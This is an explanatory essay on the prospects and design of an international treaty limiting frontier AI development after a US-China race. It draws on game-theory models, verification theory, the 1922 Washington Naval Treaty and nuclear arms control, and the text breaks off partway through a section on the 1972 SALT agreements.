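# A treaty on AI development after a race: whether states would sign one, and what it would have to contain

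## What an AI treaty is, and what it means for one to come after a race

An AI treaty would be a written agreement between states that binds them, under international law, to common rules on developing artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no global treaty limits AI development. Most proposed treaties concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters of these treaties worry that developers could lose control of such systems, and that an AI race makes this more likely. In an AI race, each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears the other will develop the technology first. The United States and China are usually named as the rivals.

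The main obstacles to an AI treaty are probably that rivals may not want to stop and may not be able to tell whether the others have stopped. The law of treaties is old and flexible, so it is probably a smaller problem.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

After negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, but for most important treaties the signature does not yet bind them to the terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty requires ratification, signing it expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a ban on very large training runs and launched one the following week would arguably break that duty, though not the ban itself.

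Ratification is the domestic approval by which a signatory becomes a party, meaning a state bound by the treaty. In the United States, it requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty enters into force only when its own conditions are met, often once a fixed number of states have ratified. It then binds only the states that consented, as the Samoa Ombudsman's *Key definitions* (2022) explains. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties, entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. An agreement between two governments needs only two ratifications and can take effect much faster.

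A state can also limit its obligations through reservations and withdrawal. A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty to exclude or modify the effect of certain provisions for itself. A reservation exempting military data centres would make most proposed AI treaties largely ineffective, but drafters can forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles. Withdrawal normally follows the treaty's own exit clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

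Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that states endorse without legal obligation. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to be legally bound. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Soft law can later become binding. States did not intend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to bind them, but its provisions have since become customary international law.

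States can also adopt similar laws without owing one another anything. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the US government. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, no foreign government had legal grounds to complain. If a treaty had required the order, the other parties would have had those grounds, and a serious breach would have entitled them to suspend their own obligations. This legal recourse is the main thing a treaty adds. No police force enforces a treaty, however, so a state deciding whether to sign still has to consider what its rival would gain by cheating.

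### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe from misuse, war between great powers, or an AI that nobody controls.

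Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is one quarter and c is 1. If both hold back, each can expect the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. If both race, the odds are still even and each expects 6 − 1 = 5. A country that races alone wins three times in four and expects 8 − 1 = 7, which leaves its rival with 4 − 1 = 3. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
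| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whether or not China races, the United States does better by racing. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to hold back does not change the payoffs.

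Now raise the cost of catastrophe from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing alone now yields 5 and joint restraint yields 6, so neither country has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The switch comes where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of winning a country gains by racing alone, multiplied by the difference in payoff between winning and losing. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

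The same arithmetic shows how much trust restraint requires. Racing improves a country's prospects by 2 whatever the rival does. Holding back avoids a loss of c, but only if the rival holds back too, since one racer is enough to bring on the danger. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when q × c is greater than 2. When c is 3, each side must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back; when c is 10, it need only be more than 20% sure. A larger c therefore reduces the trust required but never eliminates it, and in this model joint racing remains stable however large c becomes.

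That last result depends on the assumption that a single racer creates the whole danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) ties the danger to the carelessness of whoever wins, so a country that pauses and still wins avoids catastrophe. The paper puts the risk from a racing winner at 15%, a figure drawn from expert surveys. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, its formulas give two thresholds for how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, only racing is stable. Above about 8.9 times, each side pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, the rivals face the trust dilemma. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is a worse bet when nobody knows how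 much progress winning requires.

Nobody has measured these ratios, and what matters is what a small number of leaders believe them to be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, uses a simpler model in which a 10% chance of doom is enough to make joint restraint stable if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. A reader replied that an ageing leader might expect superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life, and so might value winning about as much as they dread catastrophe, in which case the chance of doom would have to be 50%.

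*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) has a good reply to those who stress the size of the prize. It argues that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but that a system strong enough to overwhelm every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, so the danger grows with the prize. The paper concedes that this does not settle the matter. A state might see a 10% risk of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that its rival will build if it abstains. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will build below 10%.

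In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that breakout, a party's secret or sudden return to forbidden development, is too easy and too rewarding. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces the passage.

### Why inspection does not simply solve the problem

The natural response to breakout is verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. A state can always prove its compliance by giving the others enough access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely do this.

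In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. The first state compares what it expects to gain by cheating with the value of the deal it would lose, multiplied by the chance of being caught. With too little monitoring, cheating pays and no promise to comply is credible. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal.

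A deal is possible without inspectors if a state's own satellites, sensors and spies, known as national technical means, reveal enough to detect cheating. If they don't, inspectors can sometimes fill the gap without revealing more than the inspected state can safely allow. When a deal would need more transparency than that, there is no deal, even though both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection carried no such risk, a deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. Easy breakout, which is Aschenbrenner's objection, therefore raises the amount of transparency a deal needs but does not by itself rule one out.

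Iraq is their most striking case. It obstructed inspections in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow the regime. Their three settings (Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, and Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

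Two of their observations carry over to AI. A limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred warheads, because a single violation matters more, so a complete halt to frontier training should be harder to verify than a high cap. Inspection is also more dangerous when it could expose other secrets, as it could at a data centre that also does military work.

### Three meanings of "after a race"

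A treaty can follow a race in three quite different situations, and each changes a different number in the game.

One is a scare during the race. An accident or a near-war persuades leaders that catastrophe is more likely or worse than they had thought, so c rises past the threshold while the prize stays as large as before. Both sides have to share the scare, because Abraham and colleagues make cooperation depend on common knowledge of the risk. If something goes wrong inside one country's laboratory and the other country never hears about it, only the first country's assessment of the risk changes. The scare may also fade before the legislatures have voted.

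Another is exhaustion or parity, where the racers find that further effort gains them too little. If racing alone lifted a country's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, instead of to 75%, racing would be worth 0.4 in the example above, and even the original cost of 1 would make restraint stable. Roussel and colleagues find the pull towards racing strongest when rivals are neck and neck, since a small sprint can then decide the contest. Parity therefore helps only once a sprint can no longer do so.

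The last is victory by one side, which then sets the terms. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war during the race, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without intolerable losses, and that the winner would still care about a safety regime. The winner might also lose control of the AI it has built, in which case nobody could dictate terms.

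### The race in December 2026, and why proposals count computing power

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, while the best models with downloadable weights, which anyone with the hardware can run, are Chinese. The size of the American lead is less certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a follower six months behind when modelling a pause, but it takes that figure from a scenario, not a measurement. Comparing public models would also miss whatever the laboratories on either side have not released.

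Whether China is racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

Proposed limits usually apply to training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 40% of capacity for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned training run will cross it. Developers can't calculate a model's capability in this way before training, and Rendall and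 colleagues describe even the assessments made afterwards as imprecise and often wrong.

Compute also leaves physical traces, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a superintelligence project from a rival that monitored energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the movements of researchers. This fits Coe and Vaynman's expectation that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't resemble anything civilian.

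A data centre is large, but the same chips can serve customers, run safety research or train a forbidden model, and satellite images cannot show which. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to restrain a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Algorithms also improve, so a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely accessible hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. A fixed compute threshold would therefore permit increasingly dangerous models, and the parties would have to keep lowering it.

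## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: a race stopped by fixed ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the clearest case of rival powers ending an arms race by agreeing to numerical limits. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the most powerful warships. The treaty had no inspectors, yet it largely stopped battleship building for more than a decade. It ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than its rivals.

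### Why three navies were willing to stop

After the First World War, the three largest navies were competing to build warships. The United States had 15 capital ships under construction, and Britain had authorised four new ones. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers.

These programmes were expensive, and voters and legislators turned against them. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023), and popular newspapers attacked warship building as waste. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told the Diet that a naval agreement would allow the country to cut military spending. American voters had rejected President Wilson's agenda in 1920, including a plan for more than 50 additional first-line vessels, according to the U.S. Navy. Senator William Borah then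 introduced a resolution directing the new president, Warren Harding, to call an arms conference. Harding resisted until public support for disarmament grew too strong.

Harding also had a threat ready, telling a friendly journalist that the United States would race if polite talk failed. British and Japanese leaders expected to lose that race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, said of competing with the Americans that "we are simply not up to it". This made agreement easier than in a prisoner's dilemma between equals, since two of the three powers expected an open race to leave them poorer and further behind. Even so, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who helped plan the conference, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the American plan.

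### Hughes's offer and the bargain over Japan's share

On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference with a detailed proposal instead of the expected welcome. In the speech, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he called for a ten-year halt to capital-ship construction and for the American, British and Japanese navies to scrap 66 ships, many of which he named. The United States would give up about 846,000 tons, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000. The American share included all 15 ships under construction, on which the government had already spent more than $330 million.

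Hughes based each navy's allowance on its existing strength, including unfinished ships, which avoided an argument about what each country needed for its defence. The result was a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. By his figures, Japan would have had about 53% of the American tonnage if both countries had completed the ships they were building and kept their existing modern ones, which may explain why Japan could tolerate an offer of 60%. Japan planned eight more ships, but it would have had to pay for them and hope that the Americans did not respond.

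Japanese naval strategists wanted 70%, which they thought they needed to win a war in the Pacific. According to Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Katō accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze would leave an American fleet advancing on Japan without strong forward bases. Japan also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, built partly with money collected by schoolchildren, and the Americans and British received extra ships in compensation. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also saw an advantage in a treaty that would shrink the American fleet as well as limit Japan's.

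American codebreakers helped Hughes hold out for 60%. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, often called the Black Chamber, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army, and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says the decrypts were of "mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already reported. They still helped by confirming which reports were true. Hughes had proposed the 60% ratio on the first day, so it did not come from the decrypts, but they probably saved him from conceding more than he had to.

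### The terms

The five powers signed on 6 February 1922, and the treaty entered into force in August 1923. The text, which *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922) prints under the title *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, set these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Equivalent in 35,000-ton ships | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
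| **Britain** | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could begin building one until November 1931. The ceilings on total capital-ship tonnage applied to replacements, so a fleet could start above its ceiling, as Britain's did at 580,450 tons. The signatories had to make ships on the scrapping list unfit for combat within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish disposing of them within eighteen.

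The drafters also had to define how to measure a ship's tonnage, since otherwise each navy could have used whatever method suited it. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

### Why the treaty worked without inspectors

The parties promised to tell one another when they authorised, began and completed each replacement ship, and to report its dimensions and displacement. The treaty gave them no right to inspect one another's shipyards.

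This arrangement was workable because battleships are, as 19FortyFive puts it, "easy to define and hard to hide". The treaty listed every capital ship the parties could keep, 70 in all. Its replacement rules allowed about three years for construction, so a power that noticed an illegal battleship on the slipway would have had time to start one of its own. This interval is a response window, the time a state has to act after another's breakout before it is too late. The parties relied on outside observation, which also kept foreign officers away from everything else in the shipyards.

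Monitoring was far from perfect. American naval intelligence relied on attachés, newspapers and professional journals, according to Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*. Before the conference it could not establish how many ships Japan was building, and it often could not determine their exact tonnage. The treaty's lists made ships easier to count, but a navy could still understate their tonnage. This was tolerable because a few thousand hidden tons mattered much less than a hidden battleship, which would have enlarged Japan's permitted fleet by a ninth.

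### How competition moved to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but the final treaty left them out. It limited each warship other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

The upper limit soon became a design target. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended building 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the building holiday a "fiction" because competition shifted to heavy cruisers and submarines. This seems too harsh, because the powers scrapped their battleships as promised and the treaty saved governments a great deal of money on their navies, even though it didn't end the rivalry.

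Closing the gap took eight years. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain insisted on having the most cruisers, the Americans wanted to extend the Washington ratio, and Japan wanted a better one. In London in 1930, negotiators allowed Japan just under 70% of American tonnage in the smaller classes overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. They also extended the battleship holiday through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. By then, however, the ratio itself had become the main source of conflict.

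### How Japan came to reject its share

Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923. His rival, Admiral Katō Kanji, had declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the 60% ratio, and he built a faction within the navy to overturn it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the London treaty through in 1930 with the emperor's help. A gunman shot him weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds. Supporters of the treaties gradually lost their positions in the navy.

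Japan then demanded parity. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty, and under the treaty's terms one party's withdrawal ended the agreement for everyone. Japanese delegates walked out of another London conference in January 1936 after the United States and Britain refused to grant parity. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker successor without Japan.

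Historians explain the collapse differently. Dingman emphasises changes in economic and political thinking. Governments in the 1920s thought cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but in the 1930s they saw warship orders as a way out of the Depression. Maurer and Maurer give more weight to American weakness. Congress had not built the navy up to its treaty limits, and Japanese admirals concluded that America's wealth would matter little if its politicians would not spend it.

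The second explanation fits well with Japan's reasons for signing. In 1922, 60% was better than Japan expected from an open race. Once its admirals doubted that the United States would race, the same 60% looked like a sacrifice. The admirals were wrong, since in the late 1930s the United States ordered a fleet that Japan could not match, but the treaty depended on what they believed at the time.

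### Compute as tonnage

In an AI treaty, compute would probably take the place of tonnage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the Washington treaty's list of named ships and sets its own limits as compute thresholds. A limit on a single training run resembles the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship, while a limit on all the AI chips in a country resembles the ceiling on a whole fleet. Only the national limit requires the parties to agree on a ratio.

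Both measures are proxies. American naval intelligence officers warned in 1921 that simple formulas could not measure relative naval power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends monitoring military compute because it can be measured and verified, but treats the close connection between compute and military risk as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

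Compute is also much harder to count than battleships. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about 32% as many. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) adjusts for the performance of each chip and puts China at roughly 10% of the US level. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on how to measure compute, with something like the treaty's definition of standard displacement, before they could discuss a ratio. They would also need better data, since estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000.

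Even an accurate count of a country's chips could mislead. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place for a leading developer to compete. States would also have less time to respond than under the naval treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a large data centre built in about four months, compared with the three years the treaty allowed for a battleship.

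### Algorithms as cruisers

Finke notes that a cap on training compute would leave algorithms and training data free to improve. Competition would most likely shift to these, as it shifted to cruisers after the Washington treaty limited battleships. Developers might also train many models just below the threshold, as navies built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, the treaty's limit. A compute cap could also encourage more research into efficiency. Dingman credits treaty and budget limits with making American naval officers more inventive in designing carriers and submarines.

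This form of displacement would be harder to correct than the naval one. Diplomats could eventually limit cruisers because they could count them, but an algorithm can spread as a file or in a researcher's head. Naval aircraft are a closer parallel. Hughes left them out of his proposal because navies could easily adapt commercial planes, and Japanese aircraft later sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

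### Whether a lagging power would accept a ratio

Some American proposals already use a compute ratio. Representative John Moolenaar wants to allow chip exports to China only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI computing power as China's. But the United States would impose this ratio on its own through export controls, and China would have no obligation to respect it.

China may be less willing to accept a fixed ratio than Japan was. Japan accepted 60% because it expected to do worse without a treaty and received a valuable concession on Pacific bases. A ratio near the current balance would give China something like 10%, which is far less attractive. Maurer and Maurer doubt that Beijing would accept nuclear limits before reaching near-parity, partly because China has no free press or domestic opposition pushing for restraint. Budget pressure to accept limits may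 also be weaker for AI, since chips can earn revenue from customers and battleships could not.

In a July 2026 article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control both because it is behind and because it intends to cheat. The first reason matches Japan's position in 1921 and would make a deal more likely. If the second is right, China's willingness to sign would be poor evidence that it meant to comply, and a treaty that relied on self-reported chip totals would be a bad deal for the United States.

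China would probably accept an equal cap on the size of training runs more easily than a fixed share of total compute. Japan resented its smaller fleet under the Washington treaty, but the 35,000-ton limit on new battleships applied to every party. An equal cap would require the leading country to give up more, since it would forgo runs that its rival could not yet match. This has some precedent in the final Washington treaty, which required the United States to forgo 771,000 tons of capital ships, compared with 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

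## Nuclear weapons: the failed plan of 1946 and the treaties after the Cuban crisis

In 1946, as in 1921, the United States opened negotiations by offering to give up a military lead, this time its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The offer failed, and the nuclear powers did not agree to restrict testing until 1963, eighteen years after the first bomb test. They did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. The later treaties succeeded largely because they required less. By the 1970s each superpower also had a large arsenal and could count the other's missiles by satellite.

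### Why the American plan relied on ownership

The American plan began with a report by five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the consultants' chairman and the official who oversaw their work. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic bombs, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work.

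Their main reason was that peaceful and military programmes need much the same plants and materials. If states ran these plants themselves, inspectors would have to watch everything that happened inside. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few talented scientists would want such a job, yet inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar process. States would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat.

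The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and own and run every dangerous plant. States could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants on their own territory.

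### Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on including it, and in his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan*, he called for immediate and certain penalties that no state could veto. The UN Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to block such penalties. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates, since a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months.

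The veto clause was probably a mistake. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised it as "unrealistic". Punishing a great power could mean war, whatever the voting rules. The UN commission's final report noted that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which they could exercise without the Security Council's permission. The clause therefore added little deterrence, but it gave the Soviet Union a principled reason to object, because most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow and the veto was its main protection against them.

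### Who gives up what first

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Under his draft convention, summarised in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), states would renounce atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and then work out measures to ensure compliance. Gromyko later said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

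Each order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped work on its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet uranium was. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in exchange for a promise it could not check. The sequencing problem is that two states might both accept the final arrangement but fail to reach it because one would be vulnerable on the way.

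Barnard and colleagues wrote that the order and timing of the steps could decide whether other states accepted the plan, and left both to negotiation. They also reassured American readers about a feature the Soviet Union had good reason to dislike. The existing plants would stay in the United States during the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

The small American arsenal made matters worse. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so a few hidden weapons could have mattered a great deal. By the 1980s each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by hiding ten.

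### The vote, and whether a better timetable would have helped

Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat during the UN debate, although the US Department of Energy describes neither side as inclined to move. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

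That left the veto over punishment and the order of disarmament unresolved. The commission approved the plan in principle on 20 December by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining. Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). On 30 December the commission adopted its final report, again by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining, as Peter Kihss reported in *1946: Creating the Postwar World* (1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

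A better timetable would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his.

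Unlike Japan's leaders in 1921, Stalin expected to catch up in an open race, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. China may likewise expect to catch up in AI. Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and a country that close to the leader may prefer to keep racing.

### What the Cuban crisis did and did not cause

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Finke cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or higher.

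The clearest result was the hotline, a direct teletype link that Washington and Moscow agreed to install in June 1963. During the crisis, Washington had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspection, so neither side gave up anything by accepting it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks had begun in 1958, partly because of public alarm about radioactive fallout, but had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test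 from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

The crisis probably helped to change Soviet minds. In August 1962, two months before it, the Americans and British offered a ban that exempted underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963 the Soviet Union accepted much the same terms. Its relations with China were also breaking down, which may also have contributed.

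The arms race continued after the crisis. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986, partly because Soviet leaders did not want to face another crisis from a position of weakness.

### The treaties and how the parties checked them

The table measures each delay from the first bomb test, in July 1945. It leaves out the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in a place where neither superpower had planned any.

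| Treaty | Delay (years) | What it limited | How parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | 18 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each side's own sensors, aircraft and satellites |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | 23 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors in states without the weapons |
| **SALT I, 1972** | 27 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means |
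| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | 27 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | 42 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means and on-site inspection |
| **START, 1991** | 46 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers per side, under agreed counting rules | National technical means, data exchanges and on-site inspection |
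| **New START, 2010** | 65 | 1,550 deployed warheads per side, under agreed counting rules | National technical means, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

Baruch had wanted automatic punishment for violators, even great powers, but none of these treaties tried to impose it. To deter cheating, each superpower relied on its ability to leave the treaty and start building again if the other cheated.

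### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

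The superpowers could agree on this because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. The United States also dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany control of nuclear weapons.

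Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the treaty has probably done a great deal of good. But many states resent its division of members into nuclear and non-nuclear states. India refused to sign, and its officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India, Pakistan and Israel all built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many non-nuclear states were also frustrated with the slow pace of disarmament, so they negotiated a complete ban in 2017. Finke counts 95 signatories to the ban, none of which has nuclear weapons.

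Inspection also had a serious gap. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites it had declared. The agency has since sought broader access, but states must accept this in a separate agreement.

An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep frontier AI and barred everyone else from it would probably cause similar resentment. The excluded states would also want something in return. The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons civilian reactors, and an AI treaty might have to offer access to powerful models or chips.

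### Parity and satellites in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. The parties later reduced the limit to one site.

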